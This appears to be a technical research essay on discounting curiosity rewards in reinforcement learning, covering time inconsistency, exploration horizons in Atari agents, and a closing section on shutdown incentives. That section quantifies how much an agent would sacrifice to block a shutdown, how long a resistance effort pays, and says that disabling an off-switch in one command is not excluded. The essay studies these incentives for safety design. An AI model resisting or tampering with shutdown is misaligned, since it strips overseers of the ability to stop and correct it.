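| Plan | Value at the first step |
|---|---|
| Explore forever | 200 |
| Work forever | 1,000 |
| Explore for 77 steps, then work forever | 1,034 |

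Exploring at step n is worth 2 × 0.99^n, and working is worth 0.999^n. Exploring is worth more for the first 77 steps, or about five seconds, after which working is worth more. But an agent that replans at every step is always at the first of those 77 steps, so it never starts working.

The best plan here depends on how much time has passed, so it is not a stationary policy, which depends only on the current situation. The situation in this example never changes, so a stationary policy can only always work, always explore, or choose between the two at random with fixed odds. None of these is worth more than 1,000.

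This is an instance of a general result from *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1994), which studies agents that maximise a sum of several discounted rewards, each with its own discount factor. Even with finitely many states and actions, every stationary policy, including randomised ones, may fall short of the best achievable value by at least some fixed amount. However, these finite problems always have an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and the time and, after some step N, only on the state.

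After that step, the largest discount factor is in charge. Carmon and Shwartz (2008), in *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting*, restate the formula that gives a safe value for N. For a task and a curiosity bonus, it is the first n for which

(γ_I / γ_E)^n · R < ε

Here R is the largest possible difference between the best and worst weighted curiosity returns from any state, and ε is the smallest loss in task return from a single wrong action. Once the inequality holds, curiosity can only break ties between actions that are equally good for the task. In the example, R is 200 and ε is 1, which gives n = 586. The formula is cautious, since the switch to this behavior actually comes at step 77.

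There is a simple way to turn this back into an ordinary problem with one discount factor. Carmon (2007), in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, does it by making the time part of the state. For curiosity, the step amounts to rewriting the total weight on the rewards at step n:

γ_E^n · e_n + β · γ_I^n · i_n = γ_E^n · [ e_n + β · (γ_I / γ_E)^n · i_n ]

The right-hand side describes an agent that discounts everything by γ_E and whose bonus weight shrinks by 0.9% at every step. If the agent carried out the plan it made at the first step, it would seek novelty at first and gradually shift to the task, whether or not it had found anything.

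### Why consistency needs a memory

A cleverer way of combining the two rewards cannot avoid the need for a clock if it must meet three fairly mild requirements. The combined preferences must follow the standard axioms of expected utility. If two options are equally good under every objective, they must be equally good under the combination. And the agent's preferences today about tomorrow's choices must match the preferences it will have tomorrow. Pitis proves that no combination that depends only on the present state can meet all three requirements for arbitrary objectives with different discount factors.

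Two objectives are enough to show the idea of the proof. If two options are equally good for curiosity but not for the task, only the task affects the combined preference between them, so the combination must discount at the task's rate. Likewise, it must discount at curiosity's rate when the options are equally good for the task but not for curiosity. It can do both only if the rates are equal.

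The way out is a non-Markovian reward, which depends on the agent's history as well as on its present state and action. The agent doesn't have to remember everything. Pitis shows that one extra number per objective is enough, and if the combination discounts at the task's rate, only curiosity's number ever changes. Call it y. It starts at 1, the agent multiplies it by γ_I/γ_E after each step, and the reward becomes

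task reward + β · y · curiosity bonus

This is the same fading weight as in Carmon's construction. A novelty bonus is also non-Markovian because it depends on what the agent has seen before. But a bonus that fades with familiarity can recover when the agent finds something new, while y keeps shrinking regardless.

A fading weight makes the first step decisive for all later ones, which Pitis considers a serious drawback. One compromise is to reset y to 1 every N steps. With N = 10,000, the agent in the example would explore for 77 steps and work for the other 9,923, then start again. Another compromise gradually forgets the past by mixing a little of the original weight back in at each step:

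new y = η · y · (γ_I / γ_E) + (1 − η)

With η = 0.999, y settles at exactly 0.1, so in the long run curiosity keeps a tenth of its original strength.

Pitis's requirements make most sense when the objectives belong to people whose preferences deserve respect. A curiosity bonus is a training aid, so its designer may not mind if the agent violates those requirements. The result still rules out the assumption that an agent with two discount factors maximises some ordinary reward with an intermediate horizon.

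### What trained agents do instead

Random network distillation uses a single policy and makes no explicit plan. The policy sees the last four frames in the default version and has no input for elapsed time. Burda and colleagues combine the two advantages with the same weights at every step of an episode.

Each update therefore depends on whether a different action now would have been better if the agent then carried on with its current policy. In the example of working and exploring, a step of exploration gains 2 and loses 1, and the future is the same either way, so the combined advantage favours exploring at every step. Training pushes the policy towards exploring forever, which has a value of 200 under the two value heads, even though working forever has a value of 1,000.

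An algorithm that maximised the value at the first step would scale the task advantage at step n by 0.999^n and the curiosity advantage by 0.99^n, so the task advantage would dominate at later steps. Without that scaling, the trained policy is closer to an equilibrium of Lattimore and Hutter's game, in which each step's action is the best response to what the agent will do at every other step.

The example is deliberately extreme. In real games, exploring often leads to points, and the bonus in random network distillation shrinks as the predictor learns. Once the weighted bonus falls below 1, the agent in the example starts to work. Because the delay lasts only as long as the novelty, a fading bonus is much safer to use with two discount factors than a lasting one like that of Never Give Up.

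Never Give Up and Agent57 avoid the inconsistency because each of their policies applies one discount factor to both rewards. The relative weight of curiosity is then β_j at every distance, and an ordinary stationary policy can be optimal. At the fork with the coin and the unseen room, the room is worth 1.5 times as much as the coin under the most curious policy in Never Give Up (β = 0.3), whether the fork is 500 steps away or immediately ahead. Under the policy without curiosity, the coin is always worth more. Agent57's meta-controller switches policies only between episodes, so the agent's priorities don't change during an episode. The drawback is that the curious policy discounts distant task rewards as steeply as distant curiosity rewards.

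## Does a shorter curiosity horizon help or weaken exploration?

A shorter curiosity horizon can either help or weaken exploration. In the main direct test, agents trained on curiosity alone found more rooms with a 1,000-step curiosity horizon than with a 100-step one, but when they also had a task reward, they performed worse with the longer horizon. Agents with 100-step horizons can still explore dozens of rooms in a row if each discovery is close to the last. They tend to fail when they must give something up now for a discovery much later.

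### The direct test

Burda and colleagues first trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge with no task reward and counted the rooms each agent found during training, out of 24 on the first level. When the curiosity return was non-episodic, agents with γ_I = 0.999 found more rooms than agents with γ_I = 0.99, and one run found 21.

They then restored the task reward and varied both discount factors:

| Rewards | γ_E | γ_I | Result |
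|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity only | – | 0.99 | fewer rooms |
| Curiosity only | – | 0.999 | more rooms |
| Curiosity and task | 0.99 | 0.99 | starting point |
| Curiosity and task | 0.999 | 0.99 | much better than the starting point |
| Curiosity and task | 0.999 | 0.999 | worse than with γ_I = 0.99 |

Burda and colleagues describe the last result as "at odds with" the experiment on curiosity alone. They also describe that earlier experiment in two ways, first writing that the agent found more rooms with the longer horizon, and later that the longer horizon made no significant difference to performance. Both may be true if "performance" means the score. An agent without a task reward has no reason to repeat a point-scoring sequence once it is familiar, so its score is a poor measure of how much it has explored.

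The results with a task reward are averages of only five runs per setting. When Burda and colleagues reran the best setting with ten new random seeds, they found "a large discrepancy in performance". They suggest two causes: an early choice, such as leaving the first room by the left or the right, can decide how a whole run turns out, and they had changed their code in the meantime. They advise other researchers to compare against their later results. Those all use γ_I = 0.99, so the finding that a longer curiosity horizon hurts rests on the older runs.

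Five runs can settle little. If the exit from the first room were a coin flip that decided whether a run went well, two groups of five runs with identical settings would differ by at least two good runs about a third of the time.

The test also doesn't include a discount factor below 0.99. At most, it shows that a horizon of 100 steps worked better than one of 1,000 for this agent in this game. It doesn't show whether 30 steps would work even better or ruin exploration.

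### Why a longer horizon might hurt only when there is a task

Noise can be at most part of the explanation. A return that covers 1,000 steps adds up many more bonuses than one that covers 100, so it is harder to tell which action made the difference. But the agents trained on curiosity alone faced the same problem and still found more rooms with the longer horizon.

Another reason for a shorter horizon is that the bonus fades during training. Random network distillation collects 128 steps from each copy of the game before it updates its networks. A 100-step horizon fits inside one round of collection, while a 1,000-step horizon spans about eight. By the time the agent gets back to a distant novelty, the predictor network has trained on more screens and the bonus may have shrunk, leaving the value head's estimate out of date.

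Some evidence suggests that this timing matters. Burda and colleagues describe the fading bonuses as stepping stones that the policy must learn to use before they disappear. Scores rose when they trained the policy on more copies of the game while keeping the predictor's speed of learning about the same. In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022) found that bonuses disrupt training if they fade slowly and have too little effect on exploration if they vanish quickly. However, the bonus also fades when curiosity is the only reward, so this explanation has the same weakness as the one based on noise.

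Competition with the task reward fits the pattern better, because it arises only when there is a task. As the previous section explained, raising γ_I to 0.999 probably caused normalisation to cut the bonus for nearby novelty to between a third and a tenth of its earlier size. This hardly matters if curiosity is the only reward, since nothing competes with the bonus. With a task reward, the same cut makes the agent favour points it already knows how to get. The longer horizon would then hurt by making the agent less curious about what is close by.

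One could test this by raising γ_I to 0.999 and increasing the bonus weight enough to keep nearby novelty at its old value. If scores recovered, the horizon itself would not be the cause of the drop. BYOL-Explore gives some reason to expect a recovery, since it used a 1,000-step curiosity horizon and still beat the human benchmark on the ten hardest exploration games. But it differs from random network distillation in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

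### Evidence from Agent57 and R2D2

For some or all of training in several games, Agent57's meta-controller favoured settings that pair a high curiosity weight with a short horizon. This is weak evidence about the horizon on its own, because a high curiosity weight always comes with a short horizon in Agent57. The controller could have favoured these settings because the curiosity helped, even if the short horizon didn't. The search for settings in Never Give Up doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon either, because the ranges Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues list cover the bonus weight, the number of policies, the sharing of data and the length of the episodic memory, but not the discount factors.

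R2D2 has no curiosity bonus, so the experiments on it show what a long task horizon can do by itself. With a fixed γ of 0.9999, R2D2 averaged −4,596 in Skiing, where the human benchmark is −4,337 and the best possible score is −3,272. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues write that this setting surpasses the human benchmark, but the average in their table is slightly below it, with a spread of about 600 points. That average is still far better than the −10,784 of another version of R2D2 in the same table.

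In games where the problem is finding any reward at all, the long horizon achieved little:

| Agent | Curiosity bonus | Longest horizon (steps) | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2, γ = 0.9999 | no | 10,000 | 1,665 | 0 |
| R2D2 with a meta-controller for γ | no | adjustable | 3,000 | 0 |
| Never Give Up | yes | 333 | 10,400 | 8,400 |

In these games, a curiosity bonus with a short horizon helped more than a very long horizon for the game score. A long horizon can't make an agent value points it has never found. The agents trained for different lengths of time, so the exact gaps between their scores mean little.

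### Why a short horizon can lead a long way

In Pitfall!, the player runs through a jungle full of hazards in search of treasure. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report that Never Give Up explored an average of 46 rooms per episode and crossed 14 before it received its first task reward. Its policies have horizons of at most 333 steps, or 22 seconds, and the most curious one has a horizon of less than seven seconds.

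The agent can get so far because each novelty lies close to the last. Suppose an agent can idle anywhere for a bonus of 0.05 per step, or walk down a corridor with a new room every 10 steps. Each new room gives a bonus of 1, and walking itself gives none. With γ = 0.99, the next room is worth 0.99^10, or 0.904, while idling for the same 10 steps is worth 0.478, so the agent walks. It faces the same choice in each new room, so it keeps walking. After 100 rooms it is 1,000 steps from where it began, although the discounted value of the 100th room's bonus was only 0.00004 at the start.

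Now suppose there is a gap in the trail: g steps with nothing new before the next room, after which the rooms continue every 10 steps without end. The agent should cross if the rooms beyond the gap are worth more than idling forever:

γ^g / (1 − γ^10) > 0.05 / (1 − γ)

The discount factor then determines the longest gap worth crossing:

| Discount factor | Longest gap worth crossing | Time in an Atari game |
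|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 27 steps | 2 seconds |
| 0.99 | 73 steps | 5 seconds |
| 0.999 | 697 steps | 46 seconds |

With all three discount factors, the agent will follow an unbroken trail for as long as it lasts. The horizon limits how long a gap the agent will cross, but not how far it travels in total. This matters for safety because an agent with a seven-second curiosity horizon can still end up very far from where it started.

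Agents do learn to cross short stretches of familiar ground to reach new places. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested their curiosity bonus, without any task reward, in randomly generated mazes whose walls change colour at every step. The agent learned to follow each branch as far as it could, then turn back, often retracing a few dozen steps to reach an unexplored part. A random network distillation agent did not learn to do this. It could collect bonuses by moving back and forth between two squares, because the changing colours always looked new.

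How the bonus fades also affects whether there are gaps in the trail of bonuses leading to unfamiliar rooms. In Never Give Up, familiar rooms give a bonus again in every episode, which leads the agent back to the edge of the area it has explored. In random network distillation, the bonus for a room shrinks over the whole of training. Each episode starts in the first room, and the nearest unfamiliar room may be hundreds of steps away, so an agent with γ_I = 0.99 starts with almost no curiosity incentive to head there.

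This may help explain the conflicting results on Montezuma's Revenge. An agent trained on curiosity alone has only its curiosity return to draw it through familiar rooms, so a longer horizon helps. When the agent also has a task reward with γ_E = 0.999, the points for keys and doors along the way can draw it through those rooms too. Similarly, episodic returns hurt exploration less when there was a task reward, and Burda and colleagues suggest this was probably because the task reward preserved useful behavior. If this explanation is right, adding a task removes most of the benefit of a longer curiosity horizon but not its drawbacks.

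### Four keys and six doors

Montezuma's Revenge also contains a problem that a trail of nearby bonuses doesn't solve. The first level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. The last room lies behind two doors, so the player has to save two keys for them by leaving two easier doors shut. Burda and colleagues found that their agent rarely did this. They conclude that their bonus is enough for local exploration, such as finding out what happens when the agent touches an object, but not for coordinated decisions over long periods.

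Saving a key doesn't lose the points for opening a door, since every door gives the same 300 points. It only delays them. Suppose the delay is 500 steps. With the settings of random network distillation, which caps the task reward for a door at 1, the delay costs 0.39 per key, or 0.79 for two. A bonus b in the last room counts for 0.5 × 0.0066 × b from that distance, so b must be about 240 to make up for the delay. With γ_I = 0.999 it would need to be only 2.6. (This leaves out normalisation and whatever is new behind the easier doors.)

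A longer horizon would therefore make saving keys much more attractive, but only once the value head has learned to predict the large bonus in the last room. It can't learn this until the agent has reached that room carrying two keys. If the agent does so only rarely, the policy has few chances to learn the route.

Agents with short curiosity horizons sometimes finish the level anyway. In a longer experiment by Burda and colleagues with γ_I = 0.99, one run visited all 24 rooms and finished the level once. In Never Give Up, the most curious policy had a horizon less than a third as long as that of the policy without curiosity, but averaged 16,800 points in this game compared with 10,400. The curious policy's scores varied a great deal between runs. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues note that scores above 16,000 require reaching the second level. They think the policy without curiosity scored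 lower because learning the route from points alone requires assigning credit over a very long period.

They also found a way to make the agent try different uses of the keys. They replaced the agent's learned features with a short description of the game: the player's position, the room, the level and the number of keys held. They cleared its memory of visited states only after every third episode. The agent then chose a different combination of keys and doors in each of the three episodes. Its average score was 14,660 in the first episode and 34,040 in the third, when it consistently reached the second level. With learned features, the agent did not vary its combinations, presumably because those features contained little information about the number of keys.

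If the state includes the number of keys the agent holds, a familiar corridor counts as new when the agent walks through it with two keys instead of one. The agent then earns bonuses along the whole route rather than having to wait until the last room. A better description of what counts as new can therefore remove the need for a longer horizon.

The original failure is close to what a designer who wants a short horizon for safety intends, because the agent doesn't hold on to a resource for a distant discovery. The experiment with hand-made features shows that changing the bonus can easily make the agent hold on to resources again, even when the change isn't aimed at the horizon.

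### Deep exploration

Deep exploration is exploration that needs a whole sequence of actions, where the early ones are worthwhile only because of what the agent can learn or reach later. A standard small test is DeepSea, designed by Osband and colleagues. Schäfer and colleagues describe it as a square grid of N rows in which the agent starts at the top left and drops one row at each step, moving either left or right. Each move to the right incurs a small penalty of 0.01/N, and the only reward, worth 1, is at the bottom right, so the agent must move right at every step to reach it. With 30 rows, an agent that acts at random succeeds about once in a billion attempts, and an agent that follows its immediate reward learns to go left.

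Tests such as DeepSea are hard but short. A 30-step task fits well within the 100-step horizon set by γ_I = 0.99, so success in DeepSea is not evidence that an agent with this discount could manage a plan of 1,000 steps.

A longer test is the diabolical lock, which has 100 columns. At each column, only one of ten actions keeps the agent on course, and that action carries a small penalty. Any other action drops the agent into a dead row it can't leave. *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (Ramesh, Kirsch and colleagues, 2022) compared random network distillation with a new bonus. After 20 million frames, random network distillation had reached column 46 on average over ten runs, and column 58 at best. The new method reached the end in every run.

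Random network distillation bases its bonus on how unfamiliar the current observation is, whereas Ramesh and colleagues base theirs on future observations. They train several networks to predict a discounted sum of random features of those observations, and the bonus is large where the predictions are wrong and the networks disagree. Once the agent falls into the dead row, its future becomes easy to predict, so the bonus drops immediately and the agent doesn't have to miss later bonuses before the loss shows up in its rewards.

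This prediction has its own discount factor, γ_z, separate from γ_I. Ramesh and colleagues normally set it to 0.6, an effective horizon of only 2.5 steps, but they also varied it in two grid worlds. In one, where the agent has to pick up a ball behind a locked door, longer prediction horizons helped up to γ_z = 0.95 (20 steps), but 0.99 was worse. In the other, where the agent passes through twelve rooms in a row, low and intermediate values did better than 0.95 or 0.99. As the corridor example suggests, this may be because the row of rooms forms a trail of nearby novelty, while the locked door creates a gap. But long predictions are also harder to learn, so other explanations are possible.

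Planning ahead for information can also make a large difference. Caron and colleagues compared two ways of using the same information-gain bonus in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. One agent added the bonus to its rewards after each real step. The other used a learned model of the car to simulate ten possible futures, each 100 steps long, and trained its policy on the bonuses predicted in them. With constant noise, the first agent never got out within 1,000 steps, while the second succeeded in 17 of 20 runs.

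Caron and colleagues did not vary the length of the imagined futures, so their experiment can't show how much of the gain came from looking 100 steps ahead instead of 10. The planner also had much more data to learn from, because it could practise in its model. In separate maze experiments, planning without the bonus helped little, which suggests the gain there came from combining planning with the bonus.

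Two other methods have an exploration horizon that can be chosen or derived. DORA, which Fox and colleagues published in 2018, extends the visit count. The agent stores a number for each action in each situation. The number starts at 1 and moves part of the way towards a target each time the agent takes that action. If the target is zero, the number depends only on how often the agent has tried the action. DORA instead sets the target to a discount factor times the number stored for the next action, so a familiar action still counts as fairly new if it leads to unfamiliar situations. With a higher discount factor, novelty further away has more effect on the count.

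The uncertainty Bellman equation, which O'Donoghue and colleagues proposed in 2017, discounts uncertainty about future rewards by γ², where γ is the task's discount factor, because multiplying a reward by γ multiplies its variance by γ². If γ is 0.999, γ² is about 0.998, which shortens the horizon from 1,000 steps to 500. This is a principled argument for an exploration horizon half as long as the task's, but random network distillation uses one a tenth as long.

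### When the horizon doesn't decide what the agent seeks

All these results concern how far ahead an agent looks for novelty. Whether the novelty is worth finding depends on the bonus, and Viteri and colleagues show that changing the discount factor cannot fix some bonuses. Their results describe policies that maximise the bonus exactly, so they don't account for the difficulties of training.

In their alarm example, a bonus for surprise favours watching the random display over finding out whether the alarm will ever ring, at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. The reason becomes clear from counting the surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin toss:

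1. At the first step, either choice produces one of four equally likely observations, so both pay 2 bits.
2. From then on, the display produces a new random colour every second step, which pays 1 bit each time. After an inspection the display stays dark and pays nothing.
3. On the steps in between, the agent observes whether the alarm rings. On average this is at least as surprising to an agent that skipped the inspection, because it knows less.

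The colours alone give the display an advantage over inspection of γ/(1 − γ²) bits, which is about 50 bits for γ = 0.99 and 0.67 for γ = 0.5. A shorter horizon shrinks this advantage but can't reverse it, because inspection never yields a larger bonus than the display at any step.

A bonus for information gained, measured as the drop in the agent's uncertainty about the alarm, gives the opposite result. An agent that inspects gains 1 bit at once and another bit on average from watching the alarm. An agent that skips the inspection also gains 2 bits on average, but only by watching and waiting. Discounting makes the earlier information worth more, so inspecting is better at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. Without discounting, the two choices tie.

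The horizon can matter for other bonuses. In another example from Viteri and colleagues, one option reveals four unknown bits at once, while the other reveals three of them one after another and never the fourth. Suppose the bonus is the total change in the agent's probabilities for the 16 possible answers. The first option then pays 1.875. If the three bits arrive on consecutive steps, the second pays

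1 + γ + γ²

which is 2.97 for γ = 0.99. The agent learns less and earns more, because it changes its mind several times. Viteri and colleagues prove that this bonus favours the less informative option for every γ from 0.9 up. By the arithmetic above, the preference reverses only when γ falls below about 0.56, a horizon of little more than two steps. A bonus for information gained pays 4 bits for the first option and at most 3 for the second, so it favours the more informative option whatever the horizon.

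## Does a short horizon remove curiosity's reason to stay alive?

A short horizon weakens the incentive to stay alive that curiosity rewards give an agent, in some designs only slightly, but doesn't remove it. Much depends on what the agent expects after a game ends. If it expects a new game, it loses only some time by dying, but if it expects nothing, it loses every bonus it would have earned.

### What curiosity loses at "game over"

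Suppose an agent earns a curiosity bonus of 1 at every step while it is alive. Under an episodic return, a "game over" takes away the whole stream of future bonuses, so the loss is

1 / (1 − γ_I)

Under a non-episodic return, the agent misses bonuses only while it replays familiar ground to get back to where it was. If the replay takes d steps and pays nothing, the loss is

(1 − γ_I^d) / (1 − γ_I)

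| What follows the "game over" | Loss at γ_I = 0.99 | Loss at γ_I = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (episodic return) | 100 | 1,000 |
| A 50-step replay (non-episodic) | 39.5 | 48.8 |
| A 1,000-step replay (non-episodic) | 100 | 632 |

How much curiosity reward an agent loses by dying can depend more on whether the return is episodic than on the horizon. Lowering γ_I from 0.999 to 0.99 cuts the loss by 90% under an episodic return, but by only 19% under a non-episodic return when the agent can get back to where it died in 50 steps. With the same 50-step replay, switching from an episodic to a non-episodic return while keeping γ_I at 0.999 cuts the loss by 95%. For any replay of up to 105 steps (7 seconds), an agent with the long horizon and a non-episodic return has less to lose than one with the short horizon and an episodic return.

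This difference can change what the agent does. Suppose jumping over a hazard earns an extra bonus of 1.5 but carries a 2% risk of a "game over". Under a non-episodic return with a 50-step replay, the risk lowers the expected return by 0.8 at γ_I = 0.99 and by 1.0 at γ_I = 0.999. Both losses are smaller than the bonus, so the agent jumps. Under an episodic return, the losses are 2 and 20 respectively, so the agent doesn't jump at either discount factor.

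The advantage of a non-episodic return shrinks as the agent gets further from the start of the game, because the replay gets longer. With a 1,000-step replay and γ_I = 0.99, the episodic and non-episodic returns are practically the same.

Under an episodic return, the sign of the bonus also matters. In their large-scale study of curiosity, Burda and colleagues point out that a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to get a high score in Breakout, while an agent with negative rewards will try to end the episode as quickly as possible. They removed the end-of-episode signal from their experiments so that it wouldn't reveal the task in this way. The bonus in random network distillation is a squared distance, which is never negative, so under an episodic return it would partly reward the agent for staying alive. Subtracting the average bonus would remove most of that effect, but an agent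 in a dull place would then gain by dying. Under a non-episodic return, adding or subtracting a constant makes no difference, because every future contains the same number of steps.

### Normalisation can undo the reduction

These losses assume the bonus stays the same size when γ_I changes. But in random network distillation, the normalisation described earlier makes the bonus about 3.2 times as large at γ_I = 0.99 as at 0.999 when bonuses are independent, and up to ten times as large when they are persistent. The next table includes this effect.

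| What follows the "game over" | Loss at γ_I = 0.999 | Loss at γ_I = 0.99, independent bonuses | Loss at γ_I = 0.99, persistent bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 316 | 1,000 |
| A 50-step replay | 48.8 | 125 | 395 |
| A 1,000-step replay | 632 | 316 | 1,000 |

In the persistent case, the shorter horizon does not reduce curiosity's incentive to stay alive under an episodic return. With a short replay, it strengthens that incentive in both cases. The increase matters only when curiosity competes with a task reward, and lowering β enough cancels it.

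### Permanent shutdown

No new game follows a permanent shutdown. For an agent that understands this, the loss is the same as under an episodic return, 100 or 1,000, however its designer handled "game over" in training. An agent trained with a non-episodic return has only met endings that led to a fresh start. If a shutdown looks like one of those, its value head will predict a restart with little new to explore, and the agent will have little learned reason to resist. An agent that plans with an accurate model of its own situation would not mistake a permanent shutdown for a restart.

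The discount factor also determines how early the agent starts to care. An agent that would otherwise earn 1 at every step should be willing to give up at most γ_I^s / (1 − γ_I) now to prevent a shutdown s steps ahead:

| Steps until shutdown | Most it would give up at γ_I = 0.99 | Most it would give up at γ_I = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 95 | 995 |
| 100 | 37 | 905 |
| 500 | 0.66 | 606 |
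| 1,000 | 0.004 | 368 |

With the short horizon, the agent gives up almost nothing to prevent a shutdown 1,000 steps away. But if the shutdown is still coming 995 steps later, when it is 5 steps away, the same agent would give up 95 to prevent it. This is the same reversal as with the coin and the unseen room, and it means the short horizon postpones the resistance instead of removing it.

Postponing it helps if resistance takes time. Suppose that blocking the shutdown takes n steps of work, during which the agent earns no bonus. The best time to start is n steps before the shutdown, and even then the work pays only if

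γ_I^n > 1 − γ_I^n

or, more simply, if γ_I^n is more than one half. That allows at most 68 steps of work at γ_I = 0.99 and 692 at γ_I = 0.999, which is about 5 seconds and 46 seconds in an Atari game. In a system that makes one decision an hour, the limits are nearly three days and four weeks. A short horizon can therefore rule out long campaigns against shutdown that serve curiosity alone. It does nothing to rule out a single command that disables the off-switch, so it works best with a switch that the agent can't block at short notice.

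The calculation also assumes that the agent earns no curiosity bonus while tampering with the switch. If tampering shows the agent something new, it earns bonuses along the way, so tampering can be worthwhile even if it takes longer. A bonus that fades as the agent learns weakens the incentive to tamper at every horizon, because an agent with little left to discover has little curiosity reward to lose.

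### Survival in mazes and Breakout

Agents with short curiosity horizons do learn to stay alive. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested Never Give Up in randomly coloured mazes where walking into a wall ended the episode. Random network distillation and a version of Never Give Up with untrained features both learned to avoid the walls, since hitting one would have limited the bonus they could collect. But they discovered almost nothing, because they only shuttled between two squares.

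The explanation makes the most sense if the return is episodic. Each new maze is as unfamiliar as the last, so an agent whose return continued into the next maze would lose little by hitting a wall.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also trained Never Give Up on Atari games without any task reward. In Breakout it averaged 383 points, compared with 30.5 for the human benchmark and 533 for the same agent trained with the task reward. They attribute the score to the exploratory policy having learned to survive. An agent whose longest horizon is about 22 seconds can therefore become very good at staying alive.

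Breakout doesn't require more than that, however. The player loses a life by missing the ball, and the ball comes back within seconds of each hit. The score is also an imperfect measure of survival, because keeping the ball in play breaks bricks, which changes the picture and so earns bonuses directly. In Pong, where a player can stay in the game without winning, the agent without task reward averaged −8.4, against 14.6 for the human benchmark.

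In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues also found that surviving longer did not always mean scoring higher. In Pong against the computer, their curious agent's episodes grew longer while its score levelled off, because it was maximising the number of times the ball bounced. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually became so long that they broke the game emulator. These agents had non-episodic returns, under which death is just another event, "to be avoided only if it is boring". In practice, the agents usually avoided dying for that reason.

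### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues noticed that agents trained with random network distillation often kept interacting with things that could kill them after collecting all the task rewards they could reliably get. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. They call this "dancing with skulls" and suggest that dangerous situations stay novel because they are hard to get into, so the agent has rarely seen them.

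Losing a life could itself earn a bonus. When Burda and colleagues plotted the bonus over one episode, several spikes came when the agent lost a life, and others came when it narrowly escaped an enemy. In their setup, losing a life also did little to reduce future bonuses, because it didn't end the episode and the curiosity return continued even after a "game over".

The behavior is consistent with the calculation for a short replay, where a modest extra bonus makes a small risk of death worthwhile. But it doesn't show that the agent was indifferent to dying. Repeatedly jumping over a skull takes skill at staying alive, and an agent seeking only the spike from a lost life could have walked into the skull.

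Seeking danger can also hinder exploration. In Pitfall!, a single-policy version of Never Give Up averaged 9,400 points with the long-term part of its bonus, which comes from random network distillation, and 15,200 without it. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues list the attraction to danger among the possible reasons, along with many rooms looking alike and an on-screen timer making familiar screens look new. Scores without the long-term part varied so much between runs that the gap may be partly due to chance.

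None of these experiments compared survival at different values of γ_I. Burda and colleagues varied γ_I but measured rooms explored and scores. A direct test would train otherwise identical agents with different curiosity horizons, hold the size of nearby bonuses fixed, and count how often each agent dies under episodic and non-episodic returns.

### Curiosity that kills the explorer

Seeking danger is harmless in a game that always restarts. Many theoretical guarantees in reinforcement learning rely on a similar assumption, ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study what happens without this assumption.

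They consider asymptotically optimal agents, whose performance approaches the best possible from their current situation in any environment that a computer could simulate. They assume that the true environment offers no "heaven", meaning no way to get nearly maximal reward forever. They then prove that for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or the agent eventually loses the ability to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. They say "incapacitated" because a real-world agent that can no longer find any way to destroy itself must have lost much of its freedom to act.

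The proof has two steps:

1. The agent must keep trying everything. If it stopped trying some course of action, it would be ignoring the possibility that one more attempt leads to heaven. An environment with that property could look exactly like the true one so far, and the agent has to do well in both.
2. If some course of action has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which approaches zero. With ε = 1%, it is 37% after 100 attempts and less than 1% after 500.

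Cohen and colleagues make no assumption about how the agent discounts, so a short horizon alone doesn't save an asymptotically optimal agent. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent has to jump to find out, but he never did, so he never learned whether he was missing out.

The best reply is that an agent doesn't need to meet this standard. Random network distillation, for example, has no such guarantee. Cohen and colleagues note that a Bayes-optimal agent, which weighs each experiment by its own probabilities, may reasonably stop exploring. In their example, one action always pays 1/2. Another pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it will never pay. With γ = 0.9, the second action is worth trying at the start. After a failed attempt at step 100,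 the chance that it will ever pay is 1 in 103, and the agent never tries it again.

In this example, a shorter horizon makes the agent more cautious. With γ = 0.99, giving up is still the better choice, but only by a narrow margin. With γ = 0.999, another attempt 12 steps later is better than giving up. But this agent explores only to earn its ordinary reward. If it also earned a large enough curiosity bonus at the moment of trying, it would try again at any curiosity horizon, because the discount factor doesn't reduce an immediate bonus.

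Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human. The more information Mentee expects to gain from exploring, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of deferring approaches zero. Its safety depends on the mentor avoiding disasters, not on a short horizon.

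### Does patience make an agent harder to shut down?

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) is about agents that won't let people turn them off, whereas Cohen and colleagues worry about agents that destroy themselves. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves that, under fairly mild conditions on their preferences, more patient agents will sacrifice more now to influence whether the button is pressed later.

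One of Thornley's examples is an agent that wants to discover facts, much like a curious agent. Suppose it would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and doesn't care whether it shuts down at the second step or spends that step discovering nothing and shuts down afterwards. It must then prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first and shutting down. So it will give up 50 facts at the first step to keep the shutdown button unpressed for one more step.

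An agent that discounts by γ has this preference whenever γ is above 50/101, or about 0.495. By this measure, an agent with a curiosity discount factor of 0.99 is still very patient. An agent would need a horizon of only a step or two to be impatient, and Thornley expects an agent with no patience to be of little use.

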